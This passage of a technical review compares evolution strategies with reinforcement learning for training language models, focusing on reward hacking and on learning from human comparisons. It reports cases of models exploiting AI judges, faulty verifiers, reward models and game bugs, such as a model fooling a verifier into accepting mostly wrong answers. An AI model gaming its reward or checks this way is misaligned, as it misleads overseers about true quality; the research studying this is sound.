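The curvatures at a peak are negative, so a sharper peak loses more. Several RL methods build in a similar preference for flatter peaks, and their results are the closest available test of whether flatness prevents reward hacking.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the best theoretical case. Suppose two responses are very similar, at a distance of at most δ, and true quality changes by at most L per unit of distance. Their true qualities can then differ by at most Lδ. If the proxy scores differ by K, and K is larger than Lδ, the proxy must be wrong about the pair. The extra Bradley–Terry loss that this causes, compared with a perfect reward model, is at least

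2 · (s(K) − s(Lδ))² · P

where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and P is the probability that the policy produces such a pair. With K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, this is about 0.02. Under further assumptions, a flat maximum in weight space makes these pairs unlikely, so one source of error shrinks.

The paper's method reduces the reward by a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. In one experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter model learned school mathematics from the verdicts of a 1.5-billion-parameter AI judge that could see the correct answers. Without the penalty, the gradient grew sharply around when the model began to hack the judge, and true accuracy collapsed. With the penalty, accuracy stayed high.

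A sharp proxy peak implies an error, but a flat region can also be wrong. The paper acknowledges that its theory doesn't show that training avoids such regions, and this is the theory's most important gap for ES. The derivation also assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, and it is hard to define a distance between two texts.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a tougher test in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts contained an exploitable loophole, then measured true reward without the loophole. They tried ordinary RL, gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which improves performance at the worst nearby setting of the weights. SAM closely resembles ES smoothing, but ES uses the average over nearby weights instead of the worst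 case.

| Method | Highest true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

After one epoch (one pass through the training data), the two methods that favour flat solutions had kept at least twice as much true reward as ordinary RL, but after two epochs they had lost all of it. Deng and colleagues describe the study as preliminary, and they appear to have run each method once. Stronger regularisation might have preserved the true reward for longer.

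The two papers don't necessarily contradict each other. The AI judge probably responded to particular kinds of formatting, so small changes in a response could remove the benefit. A loophole that works the same way on every problem rewards one simple habit, which may occupy a broad region of weights. If so, ES would at best take longer to learn it. The conciseness experiment ended after 1,000 iterations, so it can't show whether ES keeps avoiding reward hacking or only starts later.

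### Finding the exploit in the first place

Qiu and colleagues offer another explanation that doesn't depend on flatness. RL samples every token at random, and each random choice is another chance to produce a symbol that exploits the reward.

In the conciseness experiment, GRPO samples 30 responses to each of two prompts in each of 1,000 iterations, or 60,000 in total. If the model initially produces a particular nonsense answer once in 10,000 attempts, GRPO would sample it about six times even if training never made it more common. The ES candidates always output their most likely token, so they would produce that answer only if a perturbation made its tokens the most likely. If the normal first token has a probability of 90% and the nonsense token 0.01%, their logits differ by about 9.1, and a small random perturbation is unlikely to close that gap.

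Greedy decoding seems at least as plausible an explanation as smoothing for such a simple exploit. If greedy decoding protects ES, letting the candidates sample their tokens should bring the nonsense back. If smoothing protects it, sampling should make little difference, but a much smaller σ should make hacking more common. Qiu and colleagues tried σ = 0.0005, half their usual value, but that setting doesn't appear among those above the 0.85 cut-off. They also proposed that ES smooths a jagged reward landscape better than RL does, but acknowledged having no direct evidence for this.

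Greedy decoding would protect only against behaviour that is rare at the start of training. Most language models already write long, flattering or heavily formatted answers quite often, so ES can find these high-scoring answers without random token sampling.

### Exploits that evolution has found

Older work shows that evolutionary search can exploit a faulty reward. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used a simple form of ES from the 1970s to train networks with 1.7 million weights on eight Atari games. In Q*bert, where the player hops between platforms, in one run the agent found a bug. After completing the first level, it jumped around seemingly at random, the platforms started to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million without the game moving on to the next level.

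The exploit was unreliable, with the same network getting a low score in 22 of 30 evaluation games that differed only in their opening moves. Even so, its average was 263,242 points, about 16 times the average of the next-best run. An exploit that usually fails can still be worthwhile if it scores high enough when it works, and averaging over games doesn't change that. The failures also show that ES training hadn't made the network robust to small changes in the game.

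Another Q*bert agent stopped trying to complete the level and lured an enemy into following it off the edge. It lost a life each time, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, so it repeated the cycle indefinitely. In *Alien*, the best agent collected an item that made it invincible and then waited where new enemies appeared. Chrabaszcz and colleagues attribute such behaviour partly to their use of raw game scores, whereas RL experiments sometimes cap each reward.

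These results don't transfer directly to the ES that Qiu and colleagues used. Chrabaszcz and colleagues moved the weights towards only the best 50 of 798 candidates, so an exploit that helped just 6% of the population could determine the whole update. The z-score update uses every candidate and follows the average. In the same study, three Q*bert runs with the ES of Salimans and colleagues, which also uses every candidate, averaged at most 12,775 points and evidently missed the bug. But only one of the three runs with the simpler method found it, so the difference may be chance. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained no RL agents, so we can't tell from their study which family of methods exploits bugs more often.

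Joel Lehman and many co-authors later gathered similar stories from across the field in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Simulated creatures rewarded for speed grew very tall and fell over instead of learning to walk. A program-repair system passed a test for sorted output by returning an empty list. Researchers tend to remember and report the most striking cases, so the collection shows that such failures can happen but not how often they do.

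Reward hacking also occurs in recent evolutionary systems. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, uses a language model to edit programs and keeps the edits that score well. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians working with it, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. In one case, the system created a new kind of list and redefined what its length meant. An AI critic reviewed each experiment for common loopholes before the search began, but hacks still appeared regularly. AlphaEvolve searches over programs and doesn't average reward over perturbed weights, so it provides little evidence about the smoothing argument. But it shows that selecting candidates by score doesn't by itself protect against reward hacking.

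### A harder test

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a setup that could serve as a more demanding experiment. It used GRPO with a faulty verifier to train a model that already exploited the fault. Before training, the verifier accepted 69.5% of the model's answers, but only 30.5% were correct. After 20 rounds of training and 320 sampled responses, it accepted 99.4%, and only 2.2% were correct. The results moved in the same direction for all five random seeds. In this setup, exploiting the fault earns more reward than trying to solve the problem, because the model can fool the verifier more easily than it can find the correct answer.

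The mathematics gives no reason to expect ES to resist reward hacking. If c is a candidate's share of correct answers and f is its share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, its expected fitness is c + f, assuming the verifier accepts every correct answer. ES follows the slope of this sum, so when f is easier to increase than c, the update favours candidates that cheat more. Wrong answers that already make up 39% of the model's output are also not a narrow peak in fitness.

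ES might still hack more slowly than RL when both methods generate the same number of responses. With 30 candidates answering ten problems each, 320 responses are enough for only about one ES iteration. But that would also limit how much real improvement ES could make, so this comparison should also be made at equal proxy reward.

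## What happens when evolution strategies train against a learned reward model?

Few studies have trained a language model with an evolutionary method against a learned reward model, and they mostly report the proxy reward. ESSA (Evolutionary Strategies for Scalable Alignment) provides the fullest comparison with RL. Its first version, from July 2025, avoided learned rewards, and a later, expanded version added two experiments with them.

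### How ESSA works

ESSA begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. This stage freezes the original weights and trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small additions to some of the weight matrices. The adapted version of a matrix W is

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are thin matrices, like the ones EGGROLL uses for its noise. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and the adapter has rank 8, B and A contain 65,536 numbers between them.

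ESSA then cuts the number of variables much further. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains a strength, or singular value, for each. ESSA decomposes both A and B, freezes the directions and searches only over the strengths. That leaves 16 numbers for the matrix above and about 1,800 for a model with 7 billion weights.

The search itself uses CMA-ES, the adaptive form of ES. Each iteration has four steps.

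1. Draw a population of random changes to the singular values. Between 24 and 96 candidates are usually enough.
2. Rebuild each candidate's adapters and have it answer a batch of prompts.
3. Average each candidate's rewards and rank the candidates.
4. Move the centre of the search towards the best-ranked candidates, and adjust the size and shape of the next perturbations.

Having so few variables makes each update much more accurate. With 1,792 variables and 96 candidates, about 5% of the squared length of a plain ES update would lie along the gradient, compared with a few billionths when ES searches billions of weights.

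The restriction also limits what the search can exploit. Suppose supervised training gave an adapter one direction that makes answers longer and another that makes them more polite. ESSA can strengthen or weaken either, but it can't add a third that makes answers end in strange symbols. Real directions rarely separate behaviors this cleanly, but the restriction could still plausibly rule out some exotic exploits while leaving a length bias very easy to exploit.

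CMA-ES doesn't seem essential to ESSA. With the same search variables, plain ES reached 89.3% on GSM8K and CMA-ES reached 86.7%. In a shorter test, replacing the learned directions with random ones lowered accuracy only from 83.8% to 82.3%. Most of ESSA's success therefore seems to come from searching a small space around a good starting model.

### ESSA on checkable tasks

The ESSA paper compares ESSA with several RL methods on school mathematics (GSM8K) and instruction following (IFEval), where a program can check the answers. Each method had eight GPUs for two hours on GSM8K and four hours on IFEval. LoRA-GRPO trains all the adapter weights with GRPO, while full-parameter GRPO trains the whole model and skips the supervised stage. Online DPO collects preferences on new responses during training.

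| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Responses scored | IFEval accuracy | Responses scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSA | 86.7% | 489,600 | 55.5% | 1,764,000 |
| LoRA-GRPO | 82.3% | 184,320 | 48.3% | 122,880 |
| Online DPO | 81.8% | 401,408 | 55.9% | 602,112 |
| PPO | 79.1% | 15,360 | 55.9% | 51,200 |
| Full-parameter GRPO | 87.0% | 94,208 | 69.2% | 143,360 |

ESSA beat LoRA-GRPO on both tasks, but it needed far more scored responses. When the two methods used almost the same number on GSM8K (201,600 and 204,800, with rank-8 adapters), ESSA reached 85.3% and LoRA-GRPO 84.7%. That gap is smaller than the variation between random seeds.

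On IFEval, PPO matched ESSA using about 1/34 as many reward scores, and full-parameter GRPO finished nearly 14 points ahead of ESSA using 1/12 as many. ESSA used more scores than it needed, because its validation accuracy levelled off within the first hour. But even a quarter of its scores would be 3.6 times as many as LoRA-GRPO used.

### HelpSteer2: less reward and less drift

The first experiment with a learned reward used ESSA to train Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset about helpfulness. The scores came from ArmoRM, a reward model that combines ratings of several qualities. The ESSA paper describes it as a noisy signal. These are the results for rank-16 adapters.

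| Measure | Starting model | ESSA | LoRA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation reward | 1.815 | 2.913 | 3.220 |
| Mean response length | 626 | 745 (+19%) | 722 (+15%) |
| Entropy | 0.642 | 0.735 | 1.973 |
| Share of distinct word pairs | 0.201 | 0.613 | 0.733 |
| Relative parameter drift | 0 | 2.403 | 4.233 |

Entropy measures how unpredictable the model's word choices are. Relative parameter drift is the size of the change in the adapters divided by their size after supervised training.

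ESSA and LoRA-GRPO both improved the reward, but LoRA-GRPO improved it more. The same happened at rank 8 (2.909 for ESSA and 3.130 for LoRA-GRPO) and rank 32 (2.874 and 3.089). The ESSA paper claims that ESSA matches or exceeds LoRA-GRPO in its LoRA comparisons, including this one, but the paper's reward figures contradict that.

ESSA stayed much closer to the starting model in entropy and drift than LoRA-GRPO did, but it also made only 78% of LoRA-GRPO's gain in reward, so this isn't clear evidence of resistance to reward hacking. The right comparison would be with LoRA-GRPO's entropy and drift at a reward of about 2.9, which it presumably passed through on its way to 3.2.

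The two methods also searched different spaces. LoRA-GRPO could change every number in the adapters, while ESSA could change only the singular values, and that difference alone could explain ESSA's lower drift. Hoy and colleagues found the opposite when ES searched all the weights, so low drift isn't a general property of ES.

Running ES on all the adapter weights might better separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the search space than the obvious control, which is restricting GRPO to the singular values. Restricted GRPO may not work well, since on harder mathematics it raised accuracy only from 42.0% to 42.2% at rank 2, while ESSA reached 72.3%.

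Response length doesn't suggest that ESSA is more resistant than LoRA-GRPO. If the lengths and rewards come from the same checkpoints, ESSA's answers grew by about 17% per point of reward gained, and LoRA-GRPO's by about 11%. Longer answers may be more helpful, so this doesn't prove that either method exploited a length bias. But it is consistent with the earlier argument that averaging over nearby weights doesn't protect against a bias that rises steadily with length.

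The higher entropy under LoRA-GRPO is also ambiguous, since it could reflect more varied answers or more random ones. The share of distinct word pairs rose under both methods. The starting model seems to have been very repetitive, so some of that rise may be a real improvement. The developers didn't have an independent judge compare the answers, so we can't tell from this experiment which method produced the better model.

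### HH-RLHF: more reward but no judged advantage

The second experiment trained Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. A small OpenAssistant reward model supplied the scores. ESSA overtook LoRA-GRPO within the first hour and finished with a higher reward.

GPT-4o, which had played no part in training, then compared the ESSA and LoRA-GRPO models' answers to new prompts. It preferred each model's answer in 12% of cases and judged the other 76% ties. If the reward model's scores were accurate on the Bradley–Terry scale, an advantage of 0.5 would win 62% of comparisons, but ESSA won 50% if we split the ties evenly.

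The most worrying explanation is that ESSA earned its extra reward by exploiting the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward declined more steeply with smaller reward models, and the reward model here was much smaller than the language model it scored. Under this explanation, ESSA would have had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward than LoRA-GRPO, the opposite of what we would expect if ES resisted reward hacking.

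But the judge may also have missed a real difference. So many ties suggest that the answers were often very similar or that GPT-4o couldn't tell which was better. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two win rates would be about 10 percentage points with 100 prompts and about 3 points with 1,000. GPT-4o may also share some of the reward model's biases, so even a clear win for ESSA wouldn't have been conclusive.

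The comparison also leaves out the starting model. Two equally good models could both be better than the starting model, or both could be worse because training had passed the peak in gold reward. Comparing each with the starting model would distinguish these cases and need only a few more calls to the judge.

The higher training reward may also be weak evidence about the two optimisers. The developers report searching nine learning rates for LoRA-GRPO on GSM8K and IFEval, but not on the two preference tasks, where they used 10⁻⁵. On GSM8K with rank-16 adapters, that rate gave 78.9% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for the best one. A better-tuned LoRA-GRPO might have matched ESSA's reward on HH-RLHF, or widened its own lead on HelpSteer2.

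### When scoring becomes expensive

ESSA needs many scores but makes good use of parallel hardware. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, it generated 32,768 responses per iteration in about the same time that LoRA-GRPO took to generate 4,096. It also skips backpropagation and the communication it requires. ESSA reached the target accuracy on mathematics 7.8 times as fast as LoRA-GRPO on 128 GPUs, and 1.9 times as fast on 16. Part of the difference arises because LoRA-GRPO's batch size was fixed, which left it with too little work for 128 GPUs.

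In these tests, a program checked the answers almost instantly. The ESSA paper warns that a slow reward model could reduce or eliminate the method's speed advantage. We can estimate how slow it would have to be to eliminate the advantage from the paper's results on 16 GPUs.

| Method | Time to target | Responses scored |
|---|---|---|
| ESSA | 206 minutes | 622,592 |
| LoRA-GRPO | 394 minutes | 204,800 |

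ESSA saved 188 minutes, or about 11,300 seconds, but used 417,792 more scores. Suppose each score takes c seconds on one GPU, the same 16 GPUs do all the scoring, and scoring can't overlap with other work. Suppose also that both methods need the same number of responses as before. ESSA loses its advantage when

417,792 · c / 16 = 11,300

which gives c ≈ 0.43 seconds. ESSA's whole run took about 0.32 GPU-seconds per response, so scoring a response would have to take around 1.4 times as long as everything else ESSA does with it. An ordinary reward model reads a finished answer in one pass and would probably be well below that limit. An AI judge that writes out long reasoning before each verdict could easily exceed it.

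The limit is much tighter if every score costs money. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the 50 GPU-hours ESSA saves are worth about $150, or less than 0.04 cents per additional score. A judge that charges a tenth of a cent per answer would make ESSA the more expensive method, and human raters would cost far more.

These estimates assume that a learned reward doesn't change how many responses each method needs. The HelpSteer2 runs suggest that other conditions can change along with the reward. In four hours, ESSA scored only 126,000 to 144,000 responses, compared with 1,764,000 on IFEval with the same model and number of GPUs. LoRA-GRPO scored 163,840 on HelpSteer2, so ESSA no longer generated more responses. Slow scoring, longer answers and smaller batches may all have contributed.

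### EvoPref and the value of a population

ESSA combines what it learns from a population into one model, whereas *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) keeps many models. It evolved populations of 32 adapters for Mistral-7B over 50 generations, scoring each adapter on three objectives. An OpenAssistant reward model scored helpfulness, the safety classifier Llama-Guard scored harmlessness, and 100 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark measured honesty.

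EvoPref is a genetic algorithm that combines adapters as well as mutating them. It selects adapters with NSGA-II, which favours an adapter if no other is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Among equally ranked adapters, it favours those with few close neighbours. A separate archive divides the range of possible scores into 1,000 cells and keeps the best adapter found in each.

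Guo and colleagues sorted prompts into 50 clusters and measured the share of clusters on which a method was more than 60% accurate. EvoPref covered 82.5% of clusters, compared with 70.0% for ORPO, the best gradient method on this measure. Differences in general quality were much smaller. On RewardBench, a preference benchmark, EvoPref scored 75.5% and ORPO 75.0%.

Guo and colleagues conclude that evolutionary search finds more varied behaviour than gradient descent, but their experiment doesn't really isolate the effect of the search method. All four gradient baselines (DPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO) learned from a fixed set of preferences, while EvoPref could get scores for new responses throughout training. With 256 prompts per adapter in each generation, this comes to about 410,000 helpfulness scores. PPO and GRPO are gradient methods that can also use such scores, but they tested neither.

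EvoPref also produces over 100 adapters, while each baseline produces one model. A collection can easily cover more kinds of prompt than a single model, regardless of the training method. Training several DPO models on different mixtures of preferences would give a fairer comparison. When Guo and colleagues selected one EvoPref adapter for safety, it scored 74.8% on RewardBench, slightly below ORPO.

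EvoPref's coverage fell to 70.0%, the same as ORPO's, when an ablation removed its preference for less crowded regions. The variety therefore seems to depend on explicitly rewarding it, as it did when Sarkar and colleagues trained models for pass@4.

Two of the training signals reappear in the evaluation. Llama-Guard judged the safety of the final answers, and the full TruthfulQA test included the 100 questions used in training. EvoPref's lead over ORPO on TruthfulQA was 1.8 points, or about 15 of the 817 questions, so all of it could have come from those 100. Its safest adapter gave more safe answers than ORPO on a separate set of adversarial prompts (91.2% vs. 86.4%), which is better evidence of a real safety gain. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their scorers are imperfect and that they did no human evaluation.

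The most relevant result for ES comes from a little-discussed baseline, in which Guo and colleagues ran CMA-ES on a weighted sum of the three objectives. It covered slightly more clusters than ORPO (72.5%) but scored lower on all four measures of quality, with 74.0% on RewardBench. Ordinary CMA-ES tracks how every pair of variables varies together, which is impractical for the millions of weights in these adapters, so they must have used a simplified version. The result may underestimate what a well-designed ES could do, but it doesn't suggest that ES has a natural advantage with learned rewards.

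### Searching the noise in image generators

Evolutionary search can also optimise a learned reward without changing the weights of the model that generates the output. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it, and different starting noise produces different images for the same prompt. Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms*, searched over this starting noise in some runs and over rotations of it in others.

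This search is closer to best-of-n than to training, because nothing it finds for one prompt carries over to the next. GRPO methods for image generators do change the weights. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) surveys more than 200 papers on GRPO methods for images and other media, and warns that reward models for images are especially susceptible to reward hacking.

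Jajal and colleagues used 16 candidates per step for 15 steps on each of 200 prompts. Two of their rewards, ImageReward and HPSv2, came from models trained on human preferences. A genetic algorithm called CoSyNE averaged a best ImageReward score of 1.61, compared with 1.41 for random sampling. The two evolution strategies, SNES and PGPE, averaged 1.39 and 1.26, no better than random sampling. They did raise the typical candidate's score, and over 50 steps SNES kept more variety in its population than CoSyNE did.

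The higher scores don't show that people would prefer the images, because the models that guided the search also evaluated the results. Optimising ImageReward and then grading the images with HPSv2 would have been a simple partial check, though the two models may share some errors.

The clearest case of reward hacking came from a rule-based reward rather than a learned one. When Jajal and colleagues rewarded small JPEG files, the evolution strategy PGPE reduced the average best file size to 18.3 kB, compared with 66.9 kB for random sampling. Many of the images were nearly a single colour or very simple, and left out much of what the prompt described. This shows an evolution strategy exploiting a reward that omits most of what the user wants, but it doesn't measure how easily ES exploits a learned model.

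PGPE did this while searching over rotations, which keep the noise at its normal length. Jajal and colleagues introduced the rotations to preserve image quality, because noise of an unusual length produces poor images. Keeping the length normal evidently didn't keep the images faithful to the prompt.

### The missing gold-reward curve

None of the studies discussed here measures how gold reward changes as ES optimises harder against a learned reward model. The HH-RLHF experiment comes closest, but it compares only the final models. Without intermediate measurements, we can't tell whether ES reaches a higher or lower peak gold reward than RL, or whether its gold reward declines more slowly afterwards.

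Adding this measurement to the HelpSteer2 experiment would take little extra scoring. ESSA's 126,000 scores cover 30 iterations, each with 42 candidates scored on 100 prompts. Scoring one answer to each of the 500 validation prompts after every iteration would take 15,000 calls to a larger gold model. The experimenter could also use the gold model to label the proxy's training data, as Gao and colleagues did, so that the reward the proxy is trained to approximate is known.

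Thirty iterations may be too few to reach overoptimisation, so the runs should continue well past the gold reward's peak. The experimenter could then plot gold reward against proxy reward for ES and GRPO, with several random seeds for each. Running ES on all the weights as well as on singular values would show whether any advantage comes from ES itself or from ESSA's small search space.

The experiment would also need runs that train directly on the gold reward. When ESSA's developers used plain ES on mathematics with a reliable checker, validation accuracy rose to 73.2% after 54 iterations and then fell to 69.6% after 214. With 500 validation problems, the drop could be chance, or the model may have overfit its training prompts. A similar drop in gold reward under a learned reward model could have the same cause, and runs on the gold reward would show how much of the drop came from errors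 in the proxy.

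## Can evolution strategies learn from comparisons without a reward model?

A reward model turns people's comparisons into scores, but rank-based evolution strategies (ES) use only the order of the candidates' scores to compute an update. If people could rank the candidates themselves, rank-based ES wouldn't need a reward model.

*Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (2023) builds an update directly from an ordering. For each pair of candidates that a judge has ranked, the method adds the better candidate's noise and subtracts the worse candidate's noise. In the toy example with four candidates, the order was 1, 2, 3, 4, so the six pairs add up to

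3ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₃ − 3ε₄ = (6.5, 2.0)

The z-scores gave (2.5, 0.8), which points in almost the same direction.

Ranking 30 candidates takes at least 108 comparisons, even with a judge who never makes a mistake. If the candidates are sampled as 15 mirrored pairs, the judge only needs to make one comparison per pair, and the result determines whether the update adds or subtracts that pair's perturbation ε.

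### What one-bit answers cost

Even if the judge always picks the better candidate in a mirrored pair, its choice doesn't show how much better that candidate is, so a pair that barely differs in quality counts as much as one that differs a lot.

Let z be the component of a perturbation along the gradient, which follows a standard normal distribution. With exact scores, scaled to the same spread as the signs, a pair contributes E[z²] = 1 in the uphill direction on average. With signs, it contributes E[|z|] = √(2/π), or about 0.80. The random sideways part is the same size in both cases, so when the search has many dimensions, using signs multiplies the squared cosine between the update and the gradient by 2/π. Restoring it takes π/2 ≈ 1.57 times as many perturbations.

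That drawback is modest, but real judges make mistakes, and they make more of them when the candidates are similar. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a quality gap of 0.1 gives the better candidate only 52.5% of the votes. With n votes, the standard error of the vote share is 0.5/√n, so it takes 400 votes to bring the standard error down to 2.5 percentage points, the better candidate's margin above 50%. Even then, the majority would favour the worse candidate about 16% of the time.

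Spreading votes over many perturbations takes fewer votes than collecting a majority for each pair. For a small gap δ, a vote of +1 or −1 averages about δ/2, so votes are proportional to the gap on average. If the gaps between mirrored candidates have a standard deviation of 0.1, ES with one vote per pair needs about 400 times as many pairs as it would with exact scores. With a majority of 400 votes per pair, it needs only about three times as many pairs as with exact scores, but roughly 1,250 votes for every pair that exact scoring would need. Single votes are therefore about three times as efficient if people's time is the main constraint. Majorities make sense only if running the candidates takes far more resources than judging them.

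Training at the scale of Qiu and colleagues' Countdown runs would take three million judgements if a person compared each candidate's answer with the current model's. At one minute per judgement, that is 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work. Using mirrored pairs would halve the number of judgements, but they would still take about 14 years.

This is why a learned reward model usually replaces human judges. DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs to train a reward model that could then score any number of responses, whereas a direct comparison informs a single perturbation and has no further use in the ES loop. Direct comparisons still carry people's biases, but people always judge the current answers of the model being trained, so there is no fixed scorer whose errors grow as those answers become less familiar.

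Larger perturbations would make the judging easier. Doubling the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the votes needed from 400 to about 100. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* recommends the smallest perturbations whose results people can still tell apart. With language models, there is limited room to increase the perturbations, since Kaya and Hashemi lost most of the reward when they quadrupled σ.

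AI judges are another way to make comparisons affordable. In *Duel-Evolve*, Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare its own outputs, then combined the noisy judgments using a Bradley–Terry model that also tracks uncertainty. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) uses a comparison to decide whether to accept each change to an AI agent. Both methods evolve outputs or agents instead of a model's weights. An AI judge also reintroduces the style and length biases found in learned rewards.

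### Estimating a gradient from human votes

In *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang and Ying (2024) derived guarantees for this kind of method. Their main algorithm, ZPG, is close to ES with a population of one. Each iteration has five steps.

1. Choose a random direction v of length 1 and perturb the weights to θ + μv, where μ plays the role of σ.
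2. Run the current and perturbed models N times each, which gives N pairs of attempts.
3. Show each pair to M people and record the share p who prefer the perturbed model's attempt, keeping p away from exactly 0 or 1.
4. Convert each share into a reward gap. Under Bradley–Terry the gap is log(p/(1 − p)), so 600 votes out of 1,000 give a gap of 0.41.
5. Average the N gaps, multiply by d/μ, where d is the number of weights, and move the weights along v by an amount proportional to the result.

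The analysis assumes that the probability of preferring one attempt over another is a known, increasing function of the difference in their rewards. It also assumes that the average reward changes smoothly with the weights. The function doesn't have to be Bradley–Terry, but the analysis requires everyone to share the same underlying rewards, so it treats disagreement as random error.

Under these assumptions, the expected squared length of the gradient at a randomly chosen iteration is at most of the order of

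Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N

after T iterations, where H is the number of steps in an attempt. The first term is the ordinary cost of searching without gradients. The others come from having too few judges per pair and too few pairs. A small gradient means that the search has reached a fairly flat point, which need not be the best one.

Together, the three terms imply that bringing the squared gradient down to ε takes on the order of d⁸H³/ε⁵ votes, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Doubling the number of weights, d, multiplies that by 256. For four billion weights, d⁸ is about 10⁷⁷. This is a worst-case upper bound, and ES on language models already works far better than worst-case theory suggests, so the actual number of votes could be much lower. But the bound doesn't show that the method would be practical at that scale.

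The vote-counting errors also limit how small μ can be. Step 5 multiplies any error in the estimated gap by d/μ, so with a tiny perturbation, even a slight miscount causes a large error in the step. Zhang and Ying therefore use larger perturbations than is usual in gradient-free optimisation.

One experiment tested ZPG on a 5 × 5 grid where an agent collects rewards over 20 moves and each move goes the wrong way 40% of the time. A variant, ZBCPG, perturbs only some of the weights at a time. Simulated judges voted according to either the Bradley–Terry model or a Weibull formula, in which the order of presentation affects the choice. All methods received 1,000 pairs between updates.

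| Method | Bradley–Terry, 1,000 judges | Weibull, 1,000 judges | Weibull, 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 | 2.13 | 2.02 |
| ZBCPG | 1.91 | 1.90 | 2.16 |
| PPO with a reward model | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.63 |
| Online DPO | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| DPO | −4.13 | −4.25 | −4.22 |

The figures are average returns, with a margin of about 0.09. Direct voting did best in every column, though the margins of ZPG and PPO overlap in the first. Reducing the panel from 1,000 judges to 100 did little harm to returns, even though the theory requires a panel on the order of H² = 400, but it made training less stable.

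The result doesn't transfer easily to language models. The policy had only 100 parameters, and a panel of 1,000 cast a million votes per update. With so many labels, the experiment didn't test a reward model's main strength, which is reusing scarce labels. DPO's collapse is also specific to the task, because its formula assumes that actions have predictable effects. This assumption holds for text, where choosing a word always adds that word.

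### When more wins don't mean better answers

ZPG requires the formula that links rewards to votes, but the newer *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) does not. Sign-SZPO takes a majority vote on whether a perturbation helped, then moves the weights in the direction of the perturbation if it did and in the opposite direction if it didn't.

Counting votes can favor a model whose answers are worse on average. Suppose a perturbed model's answers are 2 points better on 60% of prompts and 4 points worse on the other 40%. Its average quality is 0.4 points lower, but under Bradley–Terry it wins about 54% of the comparisons, because a vote doesn't record how large the difference was. Collecting more votes makes the wrong choice more likely. ZPG avoids this by estimating the quality gap for each pair before averaging, which is why it needs many judges per pair.

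*Sign-SZPO*'s remedy is to have each judge compare two batches of D attempts and say which is better overall. The convergence guarantee includes an error that shrinks as D grows. The smallest difference in average reward that the votes can reliably detect is proportional to H/√D. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not judge large batches accurately. Comparing two sets of 50 summaries, for example, is much harder than comparing two summaries.

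An ES loop that adds up single votes has the same weakness. It optimizes for winning more often, which usually but not always means better answers on average.

### ComPO: comparisons without new judgements

Comparison-based Preference Optimization (ComPO) avoids the labelling cost by using preferences that people or AI judges have already recorded. ComPO appeared at NeurIPS 2025, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later extended it.

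ComPO perturbs the model and measures how likely it is to write the stored answers. Its comparison oracle counts a perturbation as a success if, on average over a small batch, the preferred answers become more likely and the rejected answers less likely, and as a failure otherwise. The algorithm adds the successful perturbations, subtracts the failed ones, scales the result to length 1, sets its small entries to zero and takes a step. It skips the step if 20% or fewer of the perturbations succeeded.

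ComPO is closer to DPO than to ES with human judges, because nobody judges the perturbed model's own answers, and the model doesn't have to write any during the comparison. It shows that one-bit comparisons can improve a language model, but it compares likelihoods that a computer can calculate exactly, so it doesn't show whether people can reliably compare two perturbed models.

In the ComPO paper, a noisy pair is one where the reference model gives the two answers log-likelihoods within 3 of each other, so neither is more than about 20 times as likely as the other. The label on such a pair can be correct, so ComPO's results on noisy pairs are not evidence that the method tolerates wrong labels.

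Such pairs are a problem for DPO because it trains the model to increase the difference between the two answers' likelihoods. Training can widen that difference while making both answers less likely. This effect, called likelihood displacement, shifts probability to other answers, including unsafe ones.

ComPO might avoid lowering the preferred answer's likelihood because it gives the preferred and rejected answers equal weight. Let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients of their log-likelihoods. DPO moves along g₊ − g₋. For small perturbations, the average successful perturbation in ComPO points along g₊/|g₊| − g₋/|g₋|. Suppose the gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.9. A DPO step of size η changes the preferred log-likelihood by −0.8η and the rejected one by −2.2η. With the same η, a step along the ComPO direction changes them by +0.1η and −0.2η.

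This also means that backpropagation could compute the same average direction without 1,600 random perturbations, though it would use more memory. Comparing the two methods would show whether the benefit comes from black-box search or from the rescaled gradients.

#### Benchmark results

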